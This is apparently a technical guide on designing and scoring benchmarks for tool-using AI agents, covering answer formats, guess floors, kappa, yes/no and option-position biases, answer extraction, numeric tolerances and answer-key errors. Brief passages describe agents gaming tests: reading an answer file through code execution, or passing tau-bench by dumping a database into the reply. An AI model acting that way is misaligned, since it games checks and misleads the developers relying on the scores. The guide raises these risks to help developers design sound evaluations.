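Units and format need the same care. One ToolQA question asks what percentage of flights from an airport were delayed on a given day. An agent could reply 12.5, 12.5% or 0.125, or round to a whole number. Zhuang and colleagues converted answers to a uniform format and then required an exact match, which removes some of these differences but leaves the number of decimals unspecified. Earlier research cited by Zhu and colleagues found that unstated assumptions about answer formats lowered measured performance by 5.3 per cent. Adding a sentence such as "give the answer in per cent, to one decimal place"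 to the question prevents most of these mismatches.

### Freezing the set

Once the items pass, the developer saves a fixed copy of the data and records the exact version of every tool. A new release of a chemistry library or a database program can change a default setting or the order of results, so that correct answers no longer match the key. Zhu and colleagues advise also stating the versions in the agent's prompt, so that the agent doesn't write code for a different release. They also advise against relying on outside websites that keep changing. To test an agent that reads live prices, the developer can store one day's replies from the price service and have the tool return those.

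A developer who uses a hosted model cannot freeze it in the same way. Shen and colleagues lost access to GPT-5.5 in the middle of their study, and DeepSeek replaced the version behind its service twice in October 2026. Shen and colleagues gave two of the DeepSeek versions identical inputs for 180 questions. The versions answered 130 and 131 correctly, but about one question in eight had a different outcome. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs. Each score should be reported with the model's exact version and the date.

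The agent must not be able to access the answer key. An agent that can run code, as ToolQA's can, could use a Python command to open an answer file stored in the same folder, which is easy to overlook.

The developer should also keep part of the set private, since published questions can end up in training data. Items can also leak before publication. Ten of RepLiQA's documents had gone through online services by January 2024, months before the paper appeared. To keep part of the set private, the developer therefore has to control which outside services receive it.

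Templates make it easy to keep part of a question set private, because a program can draw new values at any time. Across nine ways of choosing guides, GPT-5.6-luna scored on average 1.4 percentage points lower on the 332 new questions from Shen and colleagues than on the older ones, so there is little sign that the model had memorised the old answers. Shen and colleagues point out that the new questions share their templates with the old ones. A model trained on the published set could have learned how to handle each template without remembering any answers, and the only way to detect that would be to test it on templates the developer has never published.

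## Scoring yes/no answers

Once the question set is final, the agent answers it and a program marks the replies. Qualitative questions are the easiest to guess, but they are also the easiest to mark, because the correct answer is one of a few words, such as "yes" or "low", with no units or decimals to check.

### What guessing earns

The guess floor is the score an agent would get by guessing, or by always giving the most common answer. If half the compounds in a set pass a filter, either method scores about 50 per cent. If 90 per cent pass, always saying "pass" scores 90 per cent, so an agent that scores 88 per cent has done worse than one that ignores the question. Multiple-choice questions have lower floors. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a test for agents that run a geochemistry simulator, has 200 questions with four options each, so random guessing earns about 25 per cent. On any multiple-choice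 test, always choosing the letter that is most often correct earns more than random guessing if the correct answers are spread unevenly.

The developer should work out the floor separately for each template, because a set can be balanced overall and still be easy to guess. Suppose 90 of 100 compounds pass one filter and 10 of them pass another. Half of the 200 answers are "pass", but an agent that always answers "pass" for the first filter and "fail" for the second gets 180 right.

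In a set that is half qualitative and half quantitative, like the combined set in CACTUS, blind guessing scores about 25 per cent if the categories are balanced, because it gets half of the yes/no questions right and almost none of the numeric ones. With 500 yes/no questions among 1,000, a guesser would score within about two points of 25 per cent in 19 runs out of 20. A score near zero therefore suggests that the runs produced no readable answer, as probably happened to OLMo-1b on CACTUS with the minimal prompt.

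### Two scores that allow for guessing

Balanced accuracy is the average of an agent's accuracy on true "pass" items and its accuracy on true "fail" items. An agent that always says "pass" scores 100 per cent on the first and 0 per cent on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50 per cent however skewed the correct answers are.

Cohen's kappa compares the agent's raw accuracy with the accuracy that chance would produce:

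κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw accuracy and p_e is the accuracy expected by chance, which depends on how often each answer appears in the answer key and how often the agent gives it. Kappa is 1 for a perfect agent and 0 for one whose accuracy matches chance.

Suppose 90 of 100 compounds pass a filter and 10 fail, and an agent answers "pass" 90 times and gets 92 answers right. If its answers were unrelated to the key, the chance of both being "pass" would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the chance of both being "fail" would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. These totals mean that the agent got 86 of the 90 passing compounds and 6 of the 10 failing ones right, which gives a balanced accuracy of 78 per cent.

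Other agents with the same raw accuracy can behave very differently on these 100 compounds:

| Times the agent says "pass" | Raw accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 50% | 0 |
| 98 | 92% | 60% | 0.31 |
| 90 | 92% | 78% | 0.56 |
| 82 | 92% | 96% | 0.67 |

The agent that answers "pass" 98 times lets through eight of the ten compounds that should fail. The one that answers "pass" 82 times catches all ten but wrongly rejects eight good compounds. Both make eight errors, so their raw accuracy is the same, but a chemist screening out toxic fragments would much prefer the second agent.

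Kappa depends on the split between yes and no answers, so developers shouldn't compare kappas from sets with different splits. An agent that is right on 90 per cent of each kind of item has a kappa of 0.80 if the answers are evenly split but only 0.59 if they are split 90 to 10. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) points out that Cohen's kappa also assumes exactly two fixed raters, a condition that the answer key and the agent meet. On a widely used scale, 0.56 counts as "moderate" agreement, but Caban notes that researchers developed the scale for human raters in behavioural science and that it has no special authority for AI systems.

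Neither score makes up for having too few questions. The agent in the worked example got 6 of 10 failing compounds right, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for that share runs from about 31 to 83 per cent. To narrow it, the developer needs more questions whose answer is "fail".

### Writing questions whose answer is "no"

When a tool computes the answer key, the developer can balance the yes and no answers by running the filter on a larger pool of compounds and drawing 50 that pass and 50 that fail. This set does not have the mix that a chemist would meet in practice. To estimate everyday accuracy, the developer can weight the accuracy on each group by that group's usual share, for example 90 per cent for one and 10 per cent for the other.

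When a person or a model writes the questions, it is harder to get good "no" items, because a description of something mostly lists what it does. Hathidara, Sistla and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *ToolSense*, which tested whether models trained to memorise a catalogue of about 47,000 tools knew what those tools did. For each of 500 tools, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the tool's description and a required answer, and the model wrote a question to fit. The required answers alternated between "yes" and "no" to balance the set.

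For a "no" question, the model had to ask about a capability or type of data that a user might expect but that the description did not mention. One example in the instructions was "Does this tool support voice/audio input?" The question had to say "this tool" instead of the tool's name, which could give the answer away. If the model could not write a clear question with the required answer, it skipped that tool. In a second call, the same model accepted a question only if it was specific to the tool, had an answer supported by the description, avoided the tool's name and tested something verifiable.

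Three people independently answered 100 of the questions using the full tool descriptions, and they agreed almost perfectly. This shows that the questions are clear. It is weaker evidence that the "no" answers are true, because the descriptions the annotators relied on can leave out something a tool does. A developer who uses this method should check some of the "no" answers by running the tools.

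One of the trained models scored exactly 50.0 per cent on these questions, the score it would get by giving the same answer every time. Another scored 34.4 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Hathidara and colleagues took whichever of "Yes" or "No" the model gave the higher probability as its next word, rather than having it write a reply, so unreadable replies can't explain the lower score. A score moderately below the guessing level can therefore also come from readable answers that are consistently wrong.

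To turn a "yes" question into a "no" question, it is safer to keep the wording and change the compound than to add "not", which also tests how the model reads negation. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models 14,320 questions about what follows from statements with words like "probably" and "might". The models answered 52.3 per cent correctly when the negation was part of the adjective, as in "Is it incorrect that...?", and 33.6 per cent when the question used "not", as in "Is it not correct that...?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5 to 17.5 per cent. In ordinary English, the "not" version can sound like a request for agreement, and Sonnet's share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5 to 84.5 per cent.

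### Models that lean towards one answer

A balanced set also shows whether a model favours one answer. In the same study, Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, scored 54.8 per cent overall by saying "yes" nearly every time. It correctly answered about 94 per cent of the questions whose answer was "yes" and about 10 per cent of those whose answer was "no". Hasan and colleagues therefore rated each model by the lower of these two percentages. A model that always gives the same answer gets 0 on this measure, and one that guesses at random gets about 50.

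Nine of the 29 models scored above 50, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 57. Leaving out the negated questions raised the count only to ten. These figures probably overstate the problem for today's agents, because Hasan and colleagues turned the models' reasoning off or down wherever they could.

It is hard to predict whether a model will lean towards "yes" or "no". Some of the 29 models favoured "yes" and others "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) rephrased neutral two-option choices about legal texts as yes/no questions. In English, all five models then chose the option corresponding to "no" between 31 and 203 per cent more often. Four of the five still leaned towards "no" when Braun asked whether they disagreed, which reverses what "no" means. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

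Asking each question in two opposite forms catches only part of a model's yes/no bias. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separately measured bias towards the word "yes" or "no", towards the option printed first or last, and towards the affirmative verdict whatever its label. Across 1.35 million trials, all 23 configurations of ten frontier models showed at least one of these biases. On a scale from −1 to +1, GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost no bias towards either word (−0.03), so it would have passed a simple test with reversed questions, but its bias towards the affirmative verdict was +0.42.

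Huang used moral dilemmas, which have no answer key. A model's lean toward "yes" or "no" shows most clearly when it is undecided, and an agent that has just read "Yes" in a calculator's output has little reason to be undecided. The lean probably matters most in runs where the agent has no tools or a tool call failed. An agent that answers "no" whenever its tool breaks will still be marked right on every failed run whose true answer is "no". Reporting accuracy separately for "yes" and "no" items makes this visible.

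If a question prints several options, the position of the correct one also affects accuracy. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models on 12 sets of questions. On the sets with at least three options, a model's accuracy varied by 16.7 percentage points on average, depending on which letter held the correct answer.

The usual remedy is to ask each question several times with the options rotated, so that every option appears once in every position, and to average the results. Ok and colleagues proved that, with rotated options, the uneven use of letters is exactly the product of two quantities:

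unevenness = flip rate × skew

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's choice changes with the order. The skew measures how unevenly the answers to those questions are spread across the letters. A developer can measure both without an answer key.

Combining a model's answers to one order and its reverse roughly halved the 16.7-point variation, but accuracy rose by only 2.8 points. Part of the gain in consistency came from wrong answers, as the share of questions that the models got wrong in every order rose by 6.2 points.

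Raw accuracy can hide this kind of bias. The question-answering system in *PageRecall* (2026) scored 84 per cent on 50 questions, which looked normal, but it had chosen the last option, D, 22 times, about twice as often as chance would predict. *PageRecall* addressed this by asking each question with the options in three different orders and taking a majority vote. On a separate development set, this raised accuracy from 85.4 to 90.2 per cent, but the gain came from two changed answers, too few to show how much the vote helps.

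Rotating the options does not help if a model can recognise the correct one without the question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a test for this on legal questions. The models saw only the options, with the correct one placed in each of the four positions in turn. If a model chooses purely by position, its four accuracies add up to 100 per cent, so a higher total means the wording of the options reveals the correct answer. Models that write multiple-choice questions also place the correct answer unevenly, and *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that nearly all of them underuse D. A program should therefore shuffle the options of any question a model has drafted.

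### Reading the answer from the reply

The marking program also has to find the answer in what the agent wrote. The simplest method is whole-string matching, which accepts a reply only if it is identical to the key, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. This works if the agent answers in one word. Braun told the models to reply with just "Yes" or "No", and 99.4 per cent of the replies contained nothing else. But agents often add an explanation after a long run of tool calls, and whole-string matching then rejects correct answers.

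Substring matching accepts any reply that contains the key, so a correct reply can include an explanation, but some wrong answers also pass. The table shows how both methods would mark six possible replies to the CACTUS question about how well the gut absorbs acetylene, whose key is "low".

| Reply | Correct? | Whole-string match | Substring match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low. | yes | right | right |
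| The absorption is low. | yes | wrong | right |
| Poor. | yes | wrong | wrong |
| The absorption is not low. | no | wrong | right |
| It could be low or high. | no | wrong | right |
| High, as the TPSA is below the limit. | no | wrong | right |

The last reply passes because "below" contains "low". Searching for whole words fixes this, but not the problems with the negated reply or the one that lists both options. Agents can pass such checks without knowing the answer. Zhu and colleagues found that in a few per cent of the tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service test, an agent could pass by copying the entire database into its reply.

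A stricter program rejects a reply that contains more than one of the possible answers. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) uses this rule when the reply has no phrase such as "the answer is", and accepts an answer only if the program finds exactly one. *EffGen* (2026) describes a looser rule for multiple-choice questions, which takes the first letter when several appear. The same rule for yes/no questions would score "No toxic fragments, so yes" as "no".

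Most of these problems disappear if the developer prompts the agent to end with a fixed line, such as "Final answer: low", and the program reads only that line. But a program that accepts too few forms of an answer can still mark correct answers wrong. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, tested this method with 36 models on 15 sets of questions. On multiple-choice questions, it understated the accuracy of Qwen-3 32B by 23.8 points. Missing or unreadable lines caused only half a point of the error, and nearly all the rest came from answers that the program found but did not match to the correct one. The error lowered the model's ranking by about 18 places, while Gemma-3 27B's score was almost exact. The developer should list the forms the program will accept, such as "low", "Low" and "low absorption", and add to the list after reading some rejected replies.

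A second language model can act as the judge, given the question, the reply and the key. It can recognise that "poor" means the same as "low" and that "not low" does not. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' reference judge agreed with human markers on 97.5 per cent of 3,212 labels. Much smaller judges did badly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice general-knowledge test, Qwen-3 0.6B agreed with the reference judge only 50.2 per cent of the time, compared with 98.6 per cent for Qwen-3 14B and 88.1 per cent for scoring by the fixed answer line.

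Developers should check a judge against replies that they have marked by hand, and use kappa for this as well, because if 95 per cent of the replies are correct, a judge that approves everything agrees with the human marker 95 per cent of the time. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Blank replies should never reach the judge. Zhu and colleagues found that a judge used in WebArena, a test of agents on websites, accepted an empty reply as correct when the key was "N/A".

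Many developers combine these methods. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a program uses pattern matching to find the answer in each reply to a multiple-choice question, and a judge sees only the replies that the program could not read. The results record which method marked each item. The score excludes replies that neither method can read instead of counting them as wrong.

Leaving out runs without a readable answer is reasonable for a test of what a model knows, but it overstates how well an agent performs. Suppose an agent gives a readable answer to 60 of 100 questions and gets 54 of them right. Leaving out the other 40 gives a score of 90 per cent, although a user who asked all 100 questions would have received 54 correct answers. The first-try rule counts all 40 unreadable runs as wrong, and the developer can report how many there were beside the score.

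## Scoring numeric answers

Numeric answers are hard to guess, but marking them takes more decisions than marking a yes or no. An agent can give the same answer as 20.23 square ångströms, 20.2 square ångströms or 0.2023 square nanometres. The marking program has to find the number in the reply, convert it to the unit used in the answer key and decide whether it is close enough to the key's value.

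### Finding the number

If an agent replies, "2-mercaptoethanol has a TPSA of 20.23 Å², well below 140," a program that takes the first number gets 2 and one that takes the last gets 140, instead of 20.23. Requiring an answer line in a fixed format avoids this, as it does for yes/no questions. For *QCBench*, a set of 350 chemistry calculations, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) told models to put only the number in a LaTeX box and write the unit after it.

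The program then turns the text into a number. If it deletes commas, it reads 1,234.5 correctly but turns the European "20,23" into 2,023. If it doesn't recognise scientific notation, it reads 3.5 × 10⁻²⁷ as 3.5. Xie and colleagues' program handles whole numbers, decimals, scientific notation and fractions. *ChartAgent* (2025), which describes an agent for questions about charts, uses a language model for this step, which can also turn "seven" into 7. Its developers checked 100 examples from each dataset and found more than 97 per cent of the conversions accurate. The errors came from convoluted answers containing several numbers.

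Unit conversion is simple when the reply states its unit. One square nanometre is 100 square ångströms, so 0.2023 nm² becomes 20.23 Å². If the reply has no unit, the program has to assume the question's unit. It should not accept a number that is off by a conversion factor, because that may be a real mistake. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025), a study of medical calculations, gives the example of a model that treats 134 micromoles per litre as 134 milligrams per decilitre. For creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, that is about 88 times too high.

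Percentages are ambiguous without a per cent sign. If the answer key is 0.005, a reply of "0.5%" is right, but "0.5" could mean half a per cent or one half.

### Comparing the number with the key

Let x be the number in the reply and k the number in the answer key. Marking programs mostly use versions of four rules:

- Exact match after normalisation: x = k, once both are in the same format and unit.
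- Absolute tolerance: |x − k| ≤ a, where a is a fixed amount, such as 0.05.
- Relative tolerance: |x − k| ≤ r × |k|, where r is a fraction, such as 0.01 for 1 per cent.
- Rounding to the key's decimals: round(x, d) = k, where d is the number of decimals in the key.

A variant of the rounding rule rounds the key to as many decimals as the reply has. The table shows all of these rules applied to the TPSA key of 20.23.

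| Reply | Exact | ±0.05 | ±1% | ±5% | Reply rounded to key's decimals | Key rounded to reply's decimals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.23 | right | right | right | right | right | right |
| 20.2304 | wrong | right | right | right | right | wrong |
| 20.2 | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right |
| 20.4 | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 20 | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | right |
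| 21 | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

One per cent of 20.23 is about 0.2, so replies from 20.03 to 20.43 pass. A reply of 20.2 passes, but 20 fails, even though it is 20.23 correctly rounded to the nearest whole number. The range also accepts 20.4, which nobody could get by rounding 20.23.

Exact matching can also reject a correct answer because the way computers store decimals leaves tiny errors in the last digits. Xie and colleagues' basic marking mode allows a relative error of one in a million, which covers these errors and almost nothing else.

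### Keys near zero

A relative tolerance shrinks as the correct value approaches zero. For a LogP of 0.02, a 1 per cent tolerance accepts only replies from 0.0198 to 0.0202. A reply of 0.03 is 50 per cent off, but the error is too small to matter to a chemist, because LogP is the base-10 logarithm of a partition ratio and a difference of 0.01 changes that ratio by only about 2 per cent. At a LogP of 5, a 5 per cent tolerance allows an error of 0.25, which changes the ratio by a factor of almost 1.8.

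If the key is exactly 0, a relative tolerance accepts only 0. This happens in CACTUS, where one example molecule is acetylene, which has no polar atoms and therefore a TPSA of 0. If the key k is negative and the program divides by k instead of |k|, then |x − k| / k is never positive, so it is within any tolerance and the program accepts every reply.

An absolute tolerance fails when the key is very small. One QCBench key is 3.548 × 10⁻²⁷, and Gemma-3-27B answered 3.54 × 10⁻²⁴, which is about a thousand times too large. The two numbers differ by so little in absolute terms that a tolerance of 0.05, or even one billionth, would accept the answer.

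*TerraBench* (2026), a test of agents on Earth-system data, combines the two kinds of tolerance. It stores the settings with each numeric key and uses the largest of three values:

λ = max(a, r × |k|, f)

Here f is a minimum tolerance chosen for that type of quantity. The program divides the error |x − k| by λ, and the answer is within tolerance if the result is 1 or less. With a = 0.05, r = 0.01 and no separate minimum, the tolerance is 0.05 for the LogP of 0.02 and about 0.2 for the TPSA of 20.23. Each item has its own settings, so a developer can give LogP a purely absolute tolerance and a concentration a purely relative one.

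### A marking rule for questions about tables

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski needed a rule for 500 numeric questions about financial tables, in which some answers are large sums and others are small ratios. A reply is correct if it meets any of these conditions:

- It is within 1 per cent of the key.
- It is within 0.005 of the key.
- It has at least one decimal and equals the key rounded to the same number of decimals. For answers below one, it needs two decimals.

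If the key is a ratio, the program also applies these tests to the key multiplied by 100. A whole number never passes by rounding.

Each part prevents a different marking error. The 1 per cent condition lets the program accept 1,234 when the key is 1,234.5. The 0.005 condition is for small keys, such as 0.012, where a reply of 0.01 is 17 per cent off. Rounding lets the program accept 3.1 when the key is 3.14, a difference of 1.3 per cent, and multiplying by 100 lets it accept "12.5" when the key is 0.125.

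The other two parts of the rule limit rounding. Without the two-decimal requirement, 0.3 would pass against a key of 0.344. Without the ban on whole numbers, 1 would pass against a key of 1.4, although it is 29 per cent off. An answer of 20 would still fail against the TPSA key under this rule.

The 0.005 condition is lenient for small ratios. If the key is 0.0215, a reply of 0.026 passes despite a 21 per cent error. The same answer written as 2.6 per cent fails, because the program then compares 2.6 with 2.15. A developer whose questions often have answers of a few per cent would need a smaller margin.

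### How developers choose a tolerance

Some tolerances follow from how people use the answers. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), from the software company Databricks, has 133 questions on a century of US Treasury bulletins and requires strictly correct figures because financial work needs them. Other tolerances are conventions, such as the 5 per cent that *ChartAgent* adopts from earlier research on chart questions. In chemistry, Xie and colleagues argue for some tolerance because experimental data and rounding conventions make small differences normal.

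When the agent's own tool produced the answer key, as in CACTUS, the tolerance only needs to cover rounding. With a wide tolerance, an agent that skipped the tool and made a good estimate would also pass.

*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) varies the tolerance with the type of answer. It is built from 55 calculators on MDCalc, a website that clinicians use, and each of its 1,047 questions gives a patient's notes and asks for one value. Laboratory values, physical measurements and drug doses may be up to 5 per cent off. Dates must match exactly, and so must scores that add up points, such as CHA₂DS₂-VASc, which estimates stroke risk. Doctors use such scores to decide on treatment, so an error of one point can matter.

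In one question, the reference answer is an anion gap (a blood chemistry value) of 19.25, so replies from about 18.3 to 20.2 pass. In another, GPT-4 used the right formula and inputs for LDL cholesterol, 215 − 10 − 385/5, but answered 142 instead of 128. This reply fails because it is 11 per cent off.

Wang and colleagues consider a 5 per cent tolerance too wide for medicine, because a reply based on a faulty formula can still fall within it. To check the arithmetic, they follow MDCalc and base the tolerance on the number of decimals in the reply, allowing ±0.05 for one decimal and ±0.005 for two or more. A reply of 10.7 therefore has ten times the tolerance of a reply of 10.65, so a model can gain by giving fewer decimals.

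They also marked the choice of formula and the values taken from the notes, and a reply had to get every step right. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7 to 43.6 per cent. The tolerance was only one of several changes, so this drop doesn't measure the effect of the tolerance alone.

### Errors in the MedCalc-Bench key

Errors in the answer key probably affected MedCalc-Bench scores more than the tolerance did. For many questions, GPT-4 extracted the patient values and scripts then computed the answers. Wang and colleagues removed 108 faulty or outdated cases, about a tenth of the set. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher rate of faulty cases.

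Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search and Python, worked out each answer five times without seeing the key. An answer went into a new key when at least four runs agreed, or when three agreed and a fourth was close. By this measure, at least 27 per cent of the original answers were wrong or belonged to questions that could not be answered from the notes. One question asked for a correction for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar was low. Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed answers themselves, and agreed with the new key on 37 and the old one on 10. These were the worst cases, so the old key's overall accuracy is much higher than 10 out of 50.

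Four frontier models scored between 62.5 and 69.4 per cent against the old key in February 2026, and Ye and colleagues estimate that the old key understated such models' accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points. But most of the new key comes from a language model, which can make the same misreading in all five runs. The physicians' answers support the new key, but they cover only 50 items.

Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, checked the calculators' code against the medical sources and found more than 20 errors. In one calculator, a misspelled variable name ("liver_diease") removed the points for liver disease from the score of every patient who had it. A tolerance can't correct errors like this in the answer key, and an agent that follows the published formula is marked wrong.

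Some calculators also have several valid versions, such as the 2009 and 2021 equations for kidney function. The question has to specify the version, just as it has to specify the sulphur option for TPSA.

Krohn-Grimberghe also gave the model the formula along with the question. The accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, rose from 51.9 to 81.5 per cent. The set had therefore mostly measured whether a model remembered formulas and could do the arithmetic. He proposes turning the set into a test of tool use, with separate marks for the patient values the model extracts and for the final answer.

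### Pricing a chemical reaction

*ChemCost*, the question set in *Can Agents Price a Reaction?* (2026), uses much wider tolerances. Each of its 1,427 items describes a reaction, and the agent has to work out what the ingredients cost per gram of product. The agent has tools to look up chemicals, retrieve supplier offers, compute molecular weights and do arithmetic. The offers come from a fixed copy of a database with 230,775 prices for 2,261 chemicals.

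A script computes the answer key. For each ingredient except solvents, it calculates the mass needed for a small reaction and picks the smallest pack that contains enough, with a purity of at least 95 per cent. It then adds up the pack prices and divides the total by the grams of product that the reaction yields.

The score is the share of replies within a chosen percentage of the key:

CTA@p = (number of items with |x − k| / k ≤ p/100) / N

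CTA stands for cost tolerance accuracy, and N counts every item, including those for which the agent gave no usable number. Dividing by k is safe because costs are always positive.

The table gives the results for three agents and for three trained chemists who used the same database and rules, in per cent.

| | Within 1% | Within 10% | Within 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 16.0 | 34.6 | 50.6 |
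| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.8 | 37.0 | 49.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.1 | 24.7 | 34.6 |
| Chemists | not reported | 57.0 | 66.9 |

An agent that follows the procedure correctly gets almost exactly the answer in the key, so the wide tolerances allow for small mistakes as well as rounding. Suppose the right packs for three ingredients cost $40, $25 and $10, and the agent picks an $18 pack for the last one. Its total is $83 instead of $75, an error of 10.7 per cent, which fails at a tolerance of 10 per cent and passes at 25. Someone drawing up a rough budget might accept that answer, but the 1 per cent column is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether the agent follows purchasing rules.

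Without tools, none of these three models got more than 7.4 per cent of the answers within 25 per cent of the key, so the wide tolerance lets few guesses through. The leader depends on the tolerance, with DeepSeek V4 Pro ahead at 10 per cent and Qwen3.5-Plus ahead at 1 and 25 per cent. The gaps are between 1.2 and 2.4 points, so it is fairer to call the two models level.

### How much the marking rule changes scores

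Stricter marking lowers scores more for a model that calculates without tools than for one that uses them. *WirelessBench* (2026), a test on wireless network engineering, compared its usual tolerant marking with a 0.1 per cent error limit. GPT-4o fell from 68.0 to 51.8 per cent, while an agent that checked its answers with tools fell from 84.6 to 79.1. The agent's lead grew from about 17 points to 27, although neither system's answers changed.

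Many of the answers that lost GPT-4o marks were near misses, which do little harm in practice. Strict marking penalizes them as much as a wrong unit or a misplaced power of ten, which can be dangerous. Marking each reply both strictly and with a tolerance separates the two kinds of error, since a reply that fails both is more than a near miss.

Xie and colleagues scored 24 models at different tolerances for numeric answers. Between the tightest and the loosest setting, Grok-3's score rose from about 38 to 68 per cent and Llama-3.3-70B's from about 17 to 43 per cent. The models' ranking stayed fairly stable.

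The ranking is less stable when the models' scores are close. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models on questions about Indian financial regulation, with a small language model as the judge. All the models' scores fell within a band of 7.6 to 9.1 points. When the numeric tolerance in the judge's instructions rose from zero to 0.1 per cent and then 1 per cent, DeepSeek-R1-Distill dropped from second place to fourth and then seventh. A ranking of closely matched models therefore needs to include the tolerance used.

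A judge model can also be more lenient than a formula. Xie and colleagues marked every reply with both their tolerance program and xVerify, a small model that checks answers. They expected xVerify to be stricter, but Grok-4 scored 46.1 per cent with it and 43.3 per cent with the program. They interpret such gains as a sign that strong models correct themselves, but xVerify only marks finished replies, so it more likely accepted answers that the program rejected. In one case, xVerify accepted Grok-4's answer of −34.2 when the key was 34.2. The question was about the energy difference that corresponds to a protein pair's dissociation constant, and the sign of that difference depends on whether the proteins are joining or separating. Where the question specifies the direction, an answer with the opposite sign is wrong, and a judge that accepts it inflates the score.

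### Turning numbers into multiple choice

A developer can avoid setting a tolerance by listing four numbers and asking the model to choose one by letter. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did this for their RDKit questions, and PHREEQC-MCQ-200 does it for geochemistry. The scoring program then does not have to interpret units or decimals, but the expected score from random guessing rises from almost zero to about 25 per cent.

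The wrong options also determine what the question tests. If the options for 2-mercaptoethanol's TPSA are 0, 20.23, 75 and 140, a model that knows the molecule has one hydroxyl group can choose correctly without the calculator. Wrong options based on typical mistakes, such as a bad unit conversion, make it harder to answer without the tool. But an option of about 59, the TPSA when sulphur is counted, would also be defensible.

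The best available comparison doesn't settle how well multiple choice stands in for free answers. *DeepTumorVQA* (2026) has 2,169 multiple-choice questions about measurements on CT scans. The paper also rescored the same answers, counting a choice as correct if its value was within 5 per cent of the true one. Scores changed by only 2 to 5 points, and the order of the models stayed almost identical. The paper concludes that multiple choice is a reliable substitute for open numeric questions. But both sets of scores come from models choosing among printed options rather than producing a number, so the result mainly shows that few wrong options were close to the right one.

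*AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, replaced some free-answer fields with lists of options, which raised the chance of guessing those fields correctly from zero to between 1.3 and 25 per cent. Every model's score without the policy text rose by 0.3 to 4.8 points. The developers could not tell how much of the rise came from accepting answers that models had previously worded differently and how much from the easier task of recognising an answer in a list. They warn against comparing scores from before and after the change.

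Free numeric answers also have a guess floor if the tolerance is wide and there are few possible values. QED, for example, runs from 0 to 1. With a tolerance of ±0.05, an agent that always answers 0.5 gets about 10 per cent right if the keys are spread evenly over that range, and more if they cluster around the middle. The developer can estimate this floor by trying each key as a constant answer and counting how many of the template's keys it matches.

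## Mixed question sets: choosing the right tool and finding where runs fail

An agent that answers only numeric questions has an easier job, because the developer can leave out every tool that returns a category. In the combined CACTUS set, the agent has all ten tools instead of five, so it could pick more wrong tools.

### What the combined set adds

McNaughton and colleagues ran one model, Gemma-7b, on all three sets with both prompts. The preprint's table gives these scores, in per cent:

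| Prompt | Quantitative set | Qualitative set | Mean of the two | Combined set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 96.4 | 95.2 | 95.8 | 85.0 |
| Domain | 98.4 | 95.6 | 97.0 | 94.7 |

Each separate set has 500 questions, so the mean of their scores can be compared directly with the combined score. With the minimal prompt, Gemma-7b answered 108 fewer questions correctly when all ten tools were available, but with the domain prompt it answered only 23 fewer.

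The running times are consistent with this. With the minimal prompt, the combined run took 84 minutes and the two separate runs took 59 minutes in total, which suggests that the agent used extra steps on unproductive calls. With the domain prompt, the combined run took 43 minutes and the separate runs took 51 minutes in total.

Wrong tool choices are the most likely cause of the drop, but the scores alone don't prove it. A small model may also follow the required format less reliably when the prompt describes ten tools instead of five, because the prompt is longer. Each score comes from a single run, so part of the 23-question loss could be chance. The scores come from the preprint, but only the published article explains which tools each set offers, so the comparison assumes that both versions used the same design.

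A developer could tell the first two causes apart with one more run that keeps all ten descriptions in the prompt but names the right tool in each question. If accuracy returns to about 96 per cent, the agent was choosing badly. If it stays near 85 per cent, the longer prompt is the more likely problem.

Measuring how much accuracy a model loses when the questions are mixed requires its scores on both separate sets. With the minimal prompt, Phi-2 scored 93.6 per cent on the quantitative questions and 69.3 per cent on the combined set, but the preprint has no score for it on the qualitative set. The drop may therefore not come from difficulty in choosing tools. If the model did as well as before on the quantitative half, it got only 45 per cent of the qualitative half right, and it might have done just as badly on those questions with five tools.

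### Longer tool lists

Many agents have far more than ten tools. *InfoMosaic-Bench* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 621 questions for agents with 77 tools covering medicine and biology, finance, maps, video and the web. Each question combines several conditions. One asks for a technology company based in Austin, Texas, that made a profit in the first quarter of 2025, made a loss in the second, and met limits on revenue and share price. The agent had the tools for the question's field, or all 77 if the question crossed fields.

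Du and colleagues sorted the results of tool calls into four types:

- usage error, where the agent called the tool incorrectly;
- selection error, where it called the wrong tool;
- invalid result, where the call worked but returned nothing helpful;
- valid result, where the call returned something useful.

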